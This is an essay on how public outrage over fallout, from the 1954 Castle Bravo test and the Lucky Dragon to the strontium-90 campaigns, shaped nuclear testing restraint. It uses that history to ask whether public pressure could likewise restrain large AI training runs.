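# Public opinion, fallout and protest as informal enforcement of nuclear testing restraint, and whether AI training could draw the same pressure

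## Nuclear tests, fallout and what informal enforcement means

A nuclear test is an explosion that a government sets off to learn how a weapon behaves. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 since 1945, over half of them American (Daryl Kimball, *The CTBT at 30*, Arms Control Association, 2026). Tests in the open air scattered radioactive material, known as fallout, across the world, and from the mid-1950s people in many countries campaigned to stop them. The large nuclear powers stopped testing in stages, although the treaty banning all nuclear explosions has never entered into force. Many writers credit public opinion with part of that restraint.

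Artificial intelligence now raises the same issue. Some researchers and politicians want to limit the largest training runs, the weeks or months of computation in which a developer makes an AI model from data, but no international body could compel anyone to comply. How much to expect of public pressure on AI training depends a good deal on what such pressure actually achieved against nuclear tests.

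### Why states test, and what comes down afterwards

Testing is a key step in building a first bomb, upgrading an old one and designing a new generation, according to the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that prepares for the full test ban. Calculation alone could go badly wrong. The planners of Castle Bravo, an American test in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons (equal to 6 million tons of TNT) and got 15 megatons (National Security Archive, *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*, 2014).

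Testing in the open air was also easier at first. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, adds that it gave useful data on weapon effects and missile defence, and that its supporters in Washington thought the United States could not risk falling behind. These supporters could play down the harm because cancers take years to show up in the statistics.

Fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium atoms, produces about 200 different radioactive substances, according to a 1964 pamphlet by Gordon Dunning of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests. Where the substances end up depends mostly on how high the bomb explodes and how big it is.

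In a surface burst, the fireball touches the ground, vaporises soil, coral or water, and carries the material upwards. As the cloud cools, fission products attach to the particles, and the heavy particles fall quickly. Dunning estimated that 50 to 80 per cent of the debris from surface bursts in the megaton range falls within 24 hours. An air burst picks up no surface material and leaves little or no fallout nearby. UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, defines an air burst in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000) as an explosion at a height of at least 55 × Y^0.4 metres, where Y is the yield in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). This is about 180 metres for a 20-kiloton bomb and 870 metres for a one-megaton bomb.

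The height of a nuclear explosion can affect fallout more than its size. The Soviet Union's "Tsar Bomba" of October 1961 was the largest nuclear explosion ever, at 50 megatons, yet it did far less radiological harm than Castle Bravo. The National Security Archive attributes this to the fireball never reaching the surface. A second reason may be that most of the yield came from fusion, which adds much less to long-lived fallout than fission does. By UNSCEAR's figures, only 3 per cent of the yield, about 1.5 megatons, came from fission.

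Global fallout depends mainly on a bomb's yield. Debris from a low-altitude burst of half a megaton or less mostly stays in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and half of what remains there falls every two to four weeks. A bigger bomb pushes its debris into the stratosphere above, where it can stay for months or years and spread around the hemisphere. UNSCEAR estimates that tests above one megaton accounted for over 90 per cent of the fission energy from all 543 atmospheric tests, so a fairly small number of very large bombs caused most of the worldwide contamination. The debris fell most heavily in the temperate latitudes of the northern hemisphere, where most citizens of the testing powers lived.

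The long delay in the stratosphere also changed which isotopes reached the ground. Iodine-131 loses half its activity every eight days, so little of what entered the stratosphere remained when the debris landed. Strontium-90 has a half-life of nearly 29 years, so only 2 or 3 per cent of it decayed before landing.

Strontium-90 gets into people because it behaves chemically much like calcium. Rain brings it down on pasture, where some sticks to the grass and some enters through the roots. Dunning wrote that the surface deposit supplied most of it in years of heavy testing, and that uptake from the soil takes over once the tests stop. Cows eat the grass and pass part of the strontium into their milk. According to *Medical Therapy of Patients Contaminated with Radioactive Cesium or Iodine*, a person who drinks the milk absorbs roughly 30 per cent of the strontium through the gut, and most of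 that settles in bone, where it stays for a very long time and raises the risk of bone cancer and leukaemia. It also settles in growing teeth, which campaigners later made use of. Health officials tracked it in "strontium units" of one picocurie (a very small measure of radioactivity) per gram of calcium. The American average for milk peaked at 32 units in June 1963.

Dunning, whose employer had an interest in the result, estimated that over 70 years fallout would give the most exposed American children a bone dose equal to about 5 per cent of their dose from natural sources. Steven Simon, André Bouville and Charles Land, in *American Scientist* (2006), describe the legacy of open-air testing as a small but significant increase in thyroid cancer, leukaemia and some solid tumours. Both can be true, because a tiny added risk across hundreds of millions of people still produces cases. I suspect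 that neither the size of the dose nor the cancer risk mattered as much politically as the fact that fallout reached children through a food their parents gave them every day.

### From the first moratorium to a treaty in limbo

- November 1958 to September 1961: the United States and the Soviet Union observe a testing moratorium, a halt that either can end without breaking a treaty. The Soviet Union ends it. By total yield, 1962 and 1961 become the two heaviest years of atmospheric testing.
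- 5 August 1963: the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. France and China stay outside it and go on testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980.
- 1963 to the early 1990s: testing moves underground. Dunning reported that the rock melted by such a blast locks about 90 per cent of the fission products into a kind of glass, although some shots did leak. In 1974 Washington and Moscow agree to keep their underground tests to 150 kilotons, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes.
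- 1992: by this year Russia, Britain, France and the United States have all stopped. France announces in June 1995 that it will resume, and fires its last shot on 27 January 1996. China stops the same year.
- 10 September 1996: the UN General Assembly adopts the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions.

The 1996 treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. As of July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, but the treaty still lacked ratification by nine of the 44, including the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* calls the result a sort of limbo, in which most of the world observes an informal ban. The CTBTO counts only ten tests since the treaty opened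 for signature, and North Korea, which last tested in 2017, is the only country to have tested this century.

The informal ban is under strain. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, though it had not done so by late September 2026. Still, we need to explain why most governments have followed the ban for decades even though it is not yet binding law.

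### Five links, any of which can break

Informal enforcement means costs that publics, customers, voters and other governments impose on a rule-breaker without a court or treaty body ordering them. Five things have to happen for it to work:

1. Somebody detects the act.
2. People can tell who is to blame.
3. Enough of them pay attention.
4. They impose a cost, such as a boycott or a lost election.
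5. The government or company changes its decision because of that cost.

Informal enforcement can fail at several points. Suppose a country, Norland, promises to stop testing and then explodes a small device in a mine. If foreign seismologists can't tell the explosion from an earthquake, nothing follows. Even if they can, the mine may lie on the border with a neighbour that also has a bomb programme, and each government may accuse the other. If everyone knows Norland did it, the news may still break during a banking crash and get little coverage. If the story does run for a month and makes people abroad furious, they may have no way to put pressure on Norland because they buy nothing from it and can't vote there. Even if foreign shoppers give up Norland's wine and its exports fall by a third, the cabinet may decide that the warhead matters more than the lost trade and carry out the remaining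 tests on schedule.

If each of the five links held four times in five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). In practice, the links affect one another. For example, public attention can lead to more funding for detection, and a government that expects protest may try harder to hide what it is doing.

Even nuclear explosions can be hard to detect. The CTBTO's monitoring network detected every test that North Korea declared. But in 2026 the United States accused China of a very low-yield test in June 2020, and Kimball of the Arms Control Association calls the available seismic data inconclusive. Inspectors could settle such a dispute by visiting the site, but they have no right to do so until the test ban treaty enters into force.

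Public pressure can help create a rule or deter a government from breaking one. Before 1963, no test-ban treaty stopped the United States or the Soviet Union from testing in the open air, so the people who campaigned against those tests were trying to get a rule made. Deterrence works when a government keeps to an existing rule or promise because it expects trouble from the public otherwise. This is very hard to document, because when a test doesn't take place, it is difficult to tell whether ministers feared the voters or had no use for the test.

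Punishing a breach leaves much better evidence than deterring one, in lost sales and lost votes, but every punishment also means that deterrence failed in that case. A movement that is strong at one job may not be strong at another, since one that wins a treaty may have dispersed by the time somebody breaks it.

### Opinion and salience

Polls are a poor guide to whether people will apply pressure over an issue, because the pollster raises the subject and the respondent only has to answer. Salience is how much an issue influences people when they vote, buy or protest, and it can be low even when a large majority shares the same opinion.

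Kimball writes of "substantial" public opposition to renewed American testing, which could describe a public ready to punish a president or one that would grumble and vote as before. A candidate could even gain votes by backing tests that most voters oppose. For example, 70 of 100 voters might tell a pollster that they oppose new tests, while 30 approve. If three of the opponents would change their vote over the matter, and six of the supporters would, perhaps because those six work at the test site, a candidate who backs testing gains six votes and loses three.

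Politicians learn more about public opinion from what people do unprompted than from how they answer surveys. The National Committee for a SANE Nuclear Policy, an American campaign group founded in 1957, had 150 chapters nationwide, according to Krepon, and each needed members who would turn up in the evening.

### Three readings of the nuclear record

On one view, public pressure brought about the 1963 test ban. Xanthe Hall, in IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), writing for an international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, says flatly that protests over health and the environment led to the ban. The National Security Archive likewise links the outrage over Castle Bravo to a movement for a moratorium and then to the treaty. Science also played a part. The UN set up UNSCEAR in 1955 in response to worries about fallout, and UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016) credits the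 committee's first report with laying the scientific grounds for the negotiations. Supporting this view requires evidence that governments would have acted later, or differently, without the pressure.

A rival view holds that governments stopped testing for their own reasons. Krepon, who writes at length about the protesters, also reports that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was ready to accept a ban on atmospheric tests once his scientists had shown that they could improve weapons underground. Self-interest can favour restraint today as well. In *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025), experts expected that new American tests would lead other countries to test and so to catch up. If this view is right, the dates of the halts should follow military need more closely than public anger.

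The last view is that the public enforced limits on fallout but not on testing itself. Only about a quarter of the world's nuclear explosions took place in the atmosphere, and nearly all the others were underground. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States gave up atmospheric tests, which put strontium-90 in milk, but continued underground tests, which normally did not. France's tests of 1995–96 don't fit this view well, because they were underground and still met strong opposition across the Pacific.

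## How the Castle Bravo test made fallout a public issue

People who credit public pressure with the 1963 treaty usually start with Castle Bravo. Fallout had landed on civilians before, including Americans, without causing much trouble for the government responsible. Bravo drew a stronger reaction, largely because a fishing boat was exposed to the fallout and made it home. Within ten months, more than 20 million Japanese had signed a petition against nuclear weapons, India's prime minister had called for a halt to testing, and President Eisenhower's advisers had studied such a halt and rejected it.

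### A bomb two and a half times too big

The United States exploded the bomb, a 23,500-pound device codenamed Shrimp, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands before dawn on 1 March 1954. It yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* attributes the difference to the bomb's lithium deuteride fuel, in which 40 per cent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6. The designers did not realise how much this fuel would add to the explosion. The National Security Archive notes that the exact reason for the miscalculation is still classified.

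The planners were also wrong about where the debris would go. In Distillations' *Atomic Tuna* (2026), the historian Alex Wellerstein explains that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) expected the cloud to rise so high that its particles would stay up for weeks or months and lose most of their radioactivity before they landed. But the bomb went off at the surface and vaporised some ten million tons of sand, coral and water, much of which fell directly downwind. The US government blamed a shift in the wind. Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (2013), a history written for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, persuaded the Archive that the wind mattered less than the way the explosion, like a volcano, dumped its debris close by.

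Merril Eisenbud, who ran the AEC's health and safety laboratory, recalled that the Commission had recommended having the means to evacuate people. The military refused, he said, because an influential group insisted that the previous big hydrogen test had produced no fallout (quoted in Pierce, 2024, *It's The 70th Anniversary Of The Castle Bravo Nuclear Test*).

Fallout reached the inhabited atolls within hours. On Rongelap, about 110 miles from the explosion, it looked like snow, and children played in it. The task force evacuated 28 American servicemen from Rongerik and 236 islanders from Rongelap and Utirik, but it did not start evacuating the islanders until two days after the test. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 overexposed islanders, so well over half of them must have stayed on their atolls.

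The Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 men aboard, was about 90 miles east of Bikini and 14 miles outside the "Danger Area" that the US Navy had announced. According to the Archive, the Navy had drawn that zone to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health. The crew had no warning of a test, and American radar and spotter planes missed the boat. Gritty white flakes fell for two hours, thick enough to show footprints, while the men kept hauling in their lines. Later research put the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens, compared with the Commission's limit of 3.9 for its own staff.

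### How the secret got out

The Eisenhower administration had told the public only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year. Ten days after Bravo, the AEC announced that it had moved some Americans and islanders as a precaution during a "routine" test, and that nobody had burns. But on 14 March the Lucky Dragon docked at its home port of Yaizu with more than nine tons of tuna and a crew whose skin had blistered and whose hair was coming out in clumps. The newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* broke the story, and by 17 March American officials were discussing compensation.

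Some of the crew had brought home a little of the ash as a memento, and more of it was still on the boat. Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist from Osaka, asked the AEC what the ash contained so that doctors could treat the men, but he never got a reply. American specialists in Japan also refused to tell the doctors, on security grounds. Japanese scientists therefore analysed the ash themselves, and Japan had no atomic secrecy rules to keep the results out of the newspapers. Later that year Nishiwaki gave the data to Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London, who used it to work out part of the bomb's design. He found that a uranium shell around the bomb had also undergone fission, which made the bomb much dirtier than its promoters had claimed.

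Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, kept issuing denials that others could check. He suggested that caustic coral had burned the fishermen, and that they must have sailed into the danger area. He compared their blood counts to those of healthy American weather staff. However, according to an AEC report that the State Department sent to its Tokyo embassy in May, urine samples showed the men had taken in radioactive material, and it would be "unwise to assume at this point that all will recover". Strauss also privately told officials that the boat might be a Soviet spy ship. The US embassy asked the Japanese government about the crew's politics, and the Foreign Ministry found no communist connections.

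Contaminated fish did more than official statements to make fallout a public concern. Nishiwaki took a radiation meter to the Osaka fish market. A normal tuna would give 20 or 30 counts per minute, but fish from the Lucky Dragon gave as many as 2,000, and one reading reached 60,000. Some of the catch had already been sold to customers. Shoppers deserted the markets, and fishmongers put up signs saying they sold no radioactive tuna. Strauss maintained that American testing had affected no other fish, but inspectors kept finding contaminated catches through the summer. In July an American food official told the State Department that a West Coast cannery had found three radioactive tuna from Japan, and the Department decided for the time being not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo.

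By December Japan had dumped about a million pounds of fish. Chugoku Shimbun's *The hidden truth of the Bikini Incident* cites Japanese government figures of 486 tons of dumped fish and as many as 856 exposed ships. *Bikini*, an article on the later lives of the fishermen, counts 992 boats that had to discard fish. Either count would make the Lucky Dragon one of hundreds of affected boats.

The panic over contaminated fish ended before the contamination did. Japan had been discarding any fish that measured above 100 counts per minute, a standard it adopted from the Americans. The United States then pressed for a limit of 500, and at the end of December the Japanese government gave way, declared that fish needed no monitoring, and told local authorities to stop. The market recovered, but "the contamination still continued, of course," the historian Toshihiro Higuchi told Distillations. It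 seems that shoppers had been reacting to the measurements, and that a government could relieve much of the pressure by ending them.

Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died on 23 September 1954. The Japan Times' *Blast from the past* (2014) reports that American doctors insisted fallout was not the cause and Japanese doctors disagreed. The Archive attributes his death to liver ailments "possibly aggravated" by radiation. Even if the American doctors were right, the ash had kept him in hospital for the last six months of his life, and a more precise medical finding would probably not have changed public opinion. The *New York Times* called him the first casualty of the hydrogen bomb. The US government gave his widow a cheque for one million yen, about $2,800.

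In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for losses from Bravo and other tests, without admitting liability. This payment is the easiest result of Japanese anger to document from the first year, but it did not limit future tests.

### Who signed the petitions

The usual story that housewives in Suginami, a ward of Tokyo, started the Japanese petition is partly legend, according to *The Early Days of the Campaign Against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs* (Nishimoto, 1995). A month before the Suginami group formed, 500 fishmongers and sushi dealers met at Tokyo's Tsukiji market and started collecting signatures against the bomb and for compensation. Kenichi Sugawara, who chaired the meeting, had been a labour organiser since before the war. He and others lobbied the Suginami assembly, which voted unanimously on 17 April for a ban on hydrogen bomb tests.

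The housewives' contribution was still remarkable. Many belonged to a reading group at the local community centre, whose director, the international lawyer Kaoru Yasui, became chairman of the Suginami campaign in May. Within a month the campaign had collected 265,000 signatures, equal to 68 per cent of the ward's population. Yasui kept the words "peace movement" out of the campaign because people associated them with left-wing resistance to the American occupation. This made it easier for conservatives to join, and a Liberal Party member of the local assembly took part.

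Official bodies also backed the petition. Koike and Wang (2023), in *Why did the Japanese Antinuclear Movement Fail to Contribute to the Treaty*, trace resolutions from the Yaizu city council on 27 March to both houses of the national parliament in the first days of April. They find that more than half of the signatures came through prefectures, which they credit to local assemblies and the national federations of women's and youth groups. Ubuki (1982), in *The opening of the nationwide movement against atomic and hydrogen bombs*, also stresses the support of parliament and local assemblies.

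Nishimoto gives the total as 32.59 million signatures in a little over a year, more than a third of the Japanese population. Koike and Wang say more than 35 million. The lower number is more exact, and the difference doesn't affect the argument. But signing a petition takes little effort, and when a neighbour, a school and the local council all ask, refusing may be harder than signing. The empty fish markets are probably better evidence of how much people cared about the issue, because giving up fish was a sacrifice in a country that got much of its protein from it.

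The British petition was smaller and called for a disarmament conference and reform of the United Nations rather than an end to tests. Kate Hudson of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a group founded in 1958, describes how Tony Benn and several other Labour MPs set up the Hydrogen Bomb National Campaign in April 1954 and launched it at the Albert Hall. They collected a million signatures, by the movement's own count, and took them to Downing Street on 31 December, after which the campaign closed down.

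### What Washington considered

On 2 April 1954 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests. A declassified *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956) shows that Thomas Murray, one of the five AEC commissioners, had already proposed a moratorium on large tests to Eisenhower on 5 February, more than three weeks before Bravo. The chronology lists no further American step until early April, when the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, suggested exploring a halt to hydrogen bomb tests and Eisenhower ordered a study. Judging by these dates, the outcry probably prompted the administration to consider an idea it had already received.

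Eisenhower was open to it. He complained to his National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers, and warmongers". He also had reasons apart from world opinion. The National Security Council's minutes (1954) for 27 May record him saying that a future of nothing but more and more bombs was cause for despair, and that the United States should not simply refuse.

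His military advisers opposed it from the start. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *A Proposal for a Moratorium on Future Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1954) argued that the United States was ahead in hydrogen bombs and would lose by stopping. The Chiefs warned that the Soviet Union could catch up on theory during a pause, then break the agreement and test what it had designed. They conceded that a moratorium might bring political benefits, but expected these to be "transitory" and the military harm to be probably permanent.

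Dulles changed his mind during May. A State Department official, Merchant (1954), noted on the 25th that Dulles now feared a moratorium would hold back missile work, discourage American scientists and "boomerang" as propaganda. Two days later Dulles explained the propaganda problem to the Council. The United States wanted to exempt tests below 100 kilotons, but the Soviet Union could answer that proposal with a limit of 50 kilotons or a ban on all tests, and Washington would have no clear principle on which to refuse.

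The National Security Council made its decision on 23 June. According to its record of the meeting (1954), a pause until January 1956 would have suited the United States technically, but a longer one would not, because by that date the country would need to test a small megaton weapon for use against bombers. Dulles thought that the Soviet Union would quickly notice how well such an offer fitted American plans, and that accepting a moratorium would set nuclear weapons apart as morally bad, which the government wanted to avoid. Strauss warned that the Soviet Union could hide tests of up to 50 kilotons, and said that no agreement with it could be enforced. The Council decided that the United States should not agree to a moratorium "at this time". The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, had suggested that phrase to make the refusal sound less negative.

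Secretary Dulles claimed that everyone on his committee had wanted to reach the opposite conclusion. That is hard to believe of Strauss, who told the same meeting that offering the world a moratorium would be "essentially illusory". But even the officials who liked the idea mostly talked about world opinion as something to win. They showed little fear that it could hurt them if they kept testing, and the pause they were willing to consider would have required them to give up almost nothing.

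That summer Mason Sears, who represented the United States on the UN Trusteeship Council, gave the clearest warning about the political consequences. He thought Washington would struggle to keep the support of close allies if there was another accident like Bravo. His warning was a reason to avoid accidents, and a government could accept it without giving up tests.

After Bravo, the United States fired the remaining five shots of the Castle series by 14 May 1954 and went on testing in the Marshall Islands until August 1958. Its most visible concession to safety was to enlarge the danger zone from 57,000 to 570,000 square miles, which kept boats out of the fallout by closing more of the ocean to Japanese fishermen. In October the Japanese foreign minister asked Washington to move its tests as far away as possible or make them smaller. Koike and Wang point out that Japan could hardly demand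 an end to the tests because it depended on American protection.

American diplomats also worked to keep the proposal from coming back. In November 1954 Dulles persuaded the French prime minister, Pierre Mendès-France, to leave a moratorium out of a speech at the United Nations. Murray tried again in March 1955, arguing in his *Letter From the Commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission* that the United States was far enough ahead to accept a delay. An inter-agency group rejected the idea again that May, except as part of a wider disarmament agreement.

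Kulacki (2020), in *Housewives and Fishmongers Defeat the US Nuclear Establishment*, argues that the Japanese petition set off a chain of events that led the United States to sign the 1963 treaty. Any such influence would have had to pass through later campaigns, because the American government considered and rejected a moratorium in the year when anger over Bravo peaked.

### Why this test and not an earlier one

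The United States had already tested a large hydrogen device before Bravo. The device, called Mike, exploded in November 1952 at Enewetak, another atoll in the Marshall Islands, with a yield of more than ten megatons. According to Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the AEC decided to say nothing until the test series was over, and then to issue one cryptic line. Word leaked to a Los Angeles newspaper, but the leak had little effect. Nobody outside the programme had fallen ill or had a fallout sample to show, and the weather kept the cloud over the Pacific for a week.

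The Commission's tests had dropped fallout on Americans too. In May 1953 debris from a Nevada test called Harry drifted over St George, Utah, and most residents took cover indoors. The test group later estimated that someone there could have received up to 6 roentgens. Hewlett and Holl found no public alarm or open protest in the Utah towns, very few newspaper stories from outside the area, and only two mild inquiries from Congress. That spring the Commission got far more letters asking whether its tests were causing tornadoes.

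An AEC monitor in St George considered collecting milk from the local dairies to check it for radioactivity, but decided that a survey might frighten people and bought a few samples in shops instead. Ten months later, a scientist in Osaka who did not work for the government conducting the tests measured the radioactivity of food in a public market, and the results went to the press.

The comparison with Utah is imperfect because the Lucky Dragon's crew received a dose nearly fifty times the St George estimate and were visibly ill, so they would have attracted attention almost anywhere. But attention did not simply follow the amount of fallout. Americans in the Southwest did not stop buying food, although, according to Distillations, the US Weather Bureau reported in 1955 that the Castle tests had dropped more fallout there than anywhere else outside the tropics, and five times as much as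 on Japan.

The Lucky Dragon stood out partly because its crew were 23 named men from another country. A government can tell its own citizens that a risk is necessary for their defence, and many in Utah seem to have accepted that. It's much harder to say this to foreign fishermen who were outside the area it had told them to avoid. The tuna then made fallout a possible danger to everyone who ate fish, not only the 23 crew, and gave fishmongers a financial reason to organise. A free press kept the story going with daily reports from the hospital.

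The denials probably did as much damage as the facts. If Strauss had admitted in March that the bomb was too big and the forecast wrong, his trouble would have been brief. Instead, he made a series of claims that reporters could disprove, which gave people less reason to believe later reassurances, even sound ones. The AEC still hoped to calm the public with a report on fallout in February 1955. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Strauss told the Council shortly before the report's release that he had removed the references to genetic damage because so little was known about it.

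Japan's history also mattered, which makes Bravo a risky guide to how other publics will react. American atomic bombs had killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki less than nine years earlier. Occupation censors had kept much of the detail out of the Japanese press until 1952, so many people had only recently learned what radiation had done to the survivors. The US ambassador reported that many Japanese were asking why they were still the world's only victims of atomic bombs. The same injuries to a crew from another country, such as Peru, might have led only to a diplomatic complaint and a few weeks of headlines.

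### The islanders' petition

The Marshallese had received far more fallout than anyone in Tokyo, and they protested early. On 20 April 1954, representatives of the Congress of the Marshall Islands petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests in their area. If the tests could not be stopped, they asked for every possible precaution, safety instruction and compensation. The United States governed the islands as a UN trust territory, so the petitioners were in effect asking the UN to restrain their own rulers. They could not vote in American elections, and the United States did not need their market.

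In its reply, the United States called their suggestions "eminently reasonable" and said that the tests served general peace and security. It added that there was no medical reason to expect lasting effects on the islanders' health. The people of Utirik soon went home, but Washington repeatedly put off the return to Rongelap because the atoll was unsafe, and some islands remained uninhabitable for years.

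India's delegate at the United Nations, Krishna Menon, took up the islanders' cause and questioned whether a state could legally test weapons in a trust territory. This worried American diplomats enough that Sears urged prompt compensation for Rongelap and Utirik. Japan, which had a government to negotiate for it and an alliance that Washington wanted to keep, received its $2 million ten months after the test, but the islanders exposed to Bravo received nothing until the mid-1960s.

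## The strontium-90 campaigns and the case that they won the 1963 treaty

The American government studied a halt to nuclear testing in 1954 and rejected it, but in 1963 it signed a treaty that ended its atmospheric tests. Historians of the peace movement, above all Lawrence Wittner, credit much of this change to the campaigns against fallout that grew in the years between. Some of their evidence is good, but the most popular piece, the story that a collection of baby teeth persuaded President Kennedy, is the weakest.

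### The case for the campaigners

The best support for Wittner's view comes from what officials told one another. In 1954 Eisenhower's advisers mostly treated world opinion as something to win, but before the 1958 moratorium they were treating it as a reason not to test. Wittner quotes Eisenhower telling his weapons scientists that the country was "up against an extremely difficult world opinion situation" in *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (Foreign Policy In Focus). Dulles, who had turned against a moratorium in 1954, now warned the president that the political losses from more testing would outweigh "the slight military gains".

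By then the opponents of testing had organised. SANE introduced itself in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement that Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, wrote and 48 prominent Americans signed. It called on all countries to stop testing immediately. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, the advertisement presented a halt both as a way to end contamination and as "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments control". Cousins raised the issue of fallout partly to interest people in disarmament.

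When the moratorium broke down in 1961, some of SANE's women members thought its male leaders were reacting too slowly. Dagmar Wilson, one of these women, held a small meeting at her Washington home on 22 September, and the group called a one-day strike by phone tree and chain letter. Women in about 60 cities took part on 1 November. Robinson (2021) notes in *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* that the movement's own historian could not verify the usual figure of 50,000 strikers.

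The new group, Women Strike for Peace, kept no membership list that a congressional committee could demand. In December 1962, the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned 14 of the group's leaders. Supporters brought their children and gave the witnesses roses. The first witness, Blanche Posner, told the congressmen that mothers serving breakfast saw strontium-90 and iodine-131 as well as cereal and milk.

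The group also tried economic pressure. Under the slogan "Pure Milk Not Poison", it called for boycotts of fresh milk, explained how to use powdered milk instead, and in one campaign urged families to threaten to cancel their deliveries unless the milk was decontaminated. Any losses would have fallen on farmers and dairies, who had no say over nuclear testing. A boycott could influence the government only if the dairy industry complained loudly or the publicity worried politicians.

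Protest did affect the timing of some tests. New Politics' *An Intellectual Activist* reports that Adrian Fisher, deputy director of Kennedy's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recalled that public pressure, including pickets outside the White House, had delayed the resumption of American testing. But the United States was testing in the open air again in 1962.

Cousins played a more direct part in the treaty. Pope John XXIII had asked him to see Khrushchev about relations with the Vatican, and in November 1962 Cousins offered to carry a message from Kennedy as well. Kennedy asked him to convince Khrushchev that the United States wanted a test ban. Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours in December, and five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter with new proposals. The two governments then quarrelled over inspections, so Kennedy sent Cousins back in April 1963.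 After six hours of talks, Khrushchev accepted that the quarrel was "an honest misunderstanding". Cousins also proposed and partly drafted the conciliatory speech that Kennedy gave at American University on 10 June. In it, Kennedy announced talks in Moscow and a halt to American atmospheric tests.

Wittner argues that Cousins had this influence partly because he led a movement. That is plausible, but Cousins might have been useful to Kennedy as a magazine editor on an errand for the Pope even if SANE had never existed. Carrying messages between two leaders who both say they want a treaty is also very different from penalizing them for not having one.

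Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, made the strongest statement in the campaigners' favour. He later gave the credit for persuading Kennedy "not to the arms controllers inside government" but to Women Strike for Peace, SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling, as Robinson reports from a 1970 article in *Science*. Wiesner had been close to the decision, and as one of those arms controllers he could have claimed the credit himself. But he was recalling events years later, and his remark doesn't show what Kennedy would have done without the campaigns.

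### How much harm a small dose does

Campaigners wanted to say how many people fallout would kill, but that depended on whether small doses of radiation were harmful, which scientists had not settled. Both sides agreed that large doses caused cancer. The AEC assumed that doses below some threshold did no harm, while its critics thought the risk shrank in proportion to the dose and never reached zero.

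Estimates of the harm from low doses depend heavily on whether risk is proportional to dose or begins only above a threshold. British government scientists estimated that one rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) to the thyroid gland would cause 35 thyroid cancers per million people. If risk is proportional to dose, a child who receives 100 rads has about one chance in 286 of developing the disease, and a child who receives ten rads has about one in 2,860. If there is a threshold at 50 rads, a figure often mentioned at the time, children who receive one or ten rads will have no extra cases.

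In March 1954 Strauss, the AEC's chairman, said that fallout over the United States was far below any harmful level. He was assuming that radiation is harmless below some threshold dose. Jennifer Caron recounts in Engineering & Science, the Caltech magazine, that few people would have found this strange at a time when shoe shops had X-ray machines so that customers could look at the bones in their feet.

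Geneticists were the first to object. Hermann Muller had shown in the 1920s that radiation caused mutations in fruit flies at a rate proportional to the dose, and in September 1954 the Caltech geneticist Alfred Sturtevant said that this almost certainly applied to humans. He did not call for an end to tests and said the possible gains might be worth the risk, but he would not accept that the risk was zero.

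Others used the proportional rule to estimate numbers of victims. In 1957 the British Atomic Scientists' Association, to which Joseph Rotblat belonged, estimated that strontium-90 might eventually cause bone cancer in about 1,000 people for every megaton exploded. Pauling predicted the same year that the tests already held would cause a million early deaths and serious defects in 200,000 children. History News Network's *Children's Teeth, Collected Decades Ago, Can Show the Damage of Nuclear Testing* reports that he later charged that tests up to 1958 would ultimately produce about a million children with serious defects and two million deaths before or soon after birth. All these estimates multiplied a tiny and uncertain risk by the world's population, so a modest change in the assumptions could add or remove hundreds of thousands of victims.

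Pauling also set out to show that many scientists shared his worry. After giving a speech at Washington University in St. Louis in 1957, he worked with the physicist Edward Condon and the biologist Barry Commoner to draft a petition to halt nuclear tests. According to The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy*, 9,235 scientists had signed it by the time he presented it to the United Nations in January 1958. Their signatures couldn't settle the threshold question, but they made it harder to dismiss opponents of testing as people who didn't understand the science.

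The better evidence came from medicine. In 1956 the British physician Alice Stewart and her coworkers reported that a single X-ray of a pregnant woman doubled her child's chance of dying of cancer. The next year Edward Lewis, another Caltech geneticist, compared atomic bomb survivors, two groups of patients treated with X-rays, and radiologists. He found that leukaemia rose in proportion to dose, with no sign of a threshold.

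The two sides still disagreed sharply in August 1963, when a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on fallout. The physicist Ernest Sternglass, a fierce critic of the AEC who testified there, described the hearings in *Secret Fallout, Low-Level Radiation from Hiroshima to TMI*, which Ratcliffe posted online in 1993. Brian MacMahon, whose study had found about 40 per cent more cancer deaths among children X-rayed in the womb, testified that any threshold for leukaemia must lie below two rads. Shields Warren, who had been the first head of the AEC's biology and medicine division, showed a chart that listed "no detectable effect" at one rad.

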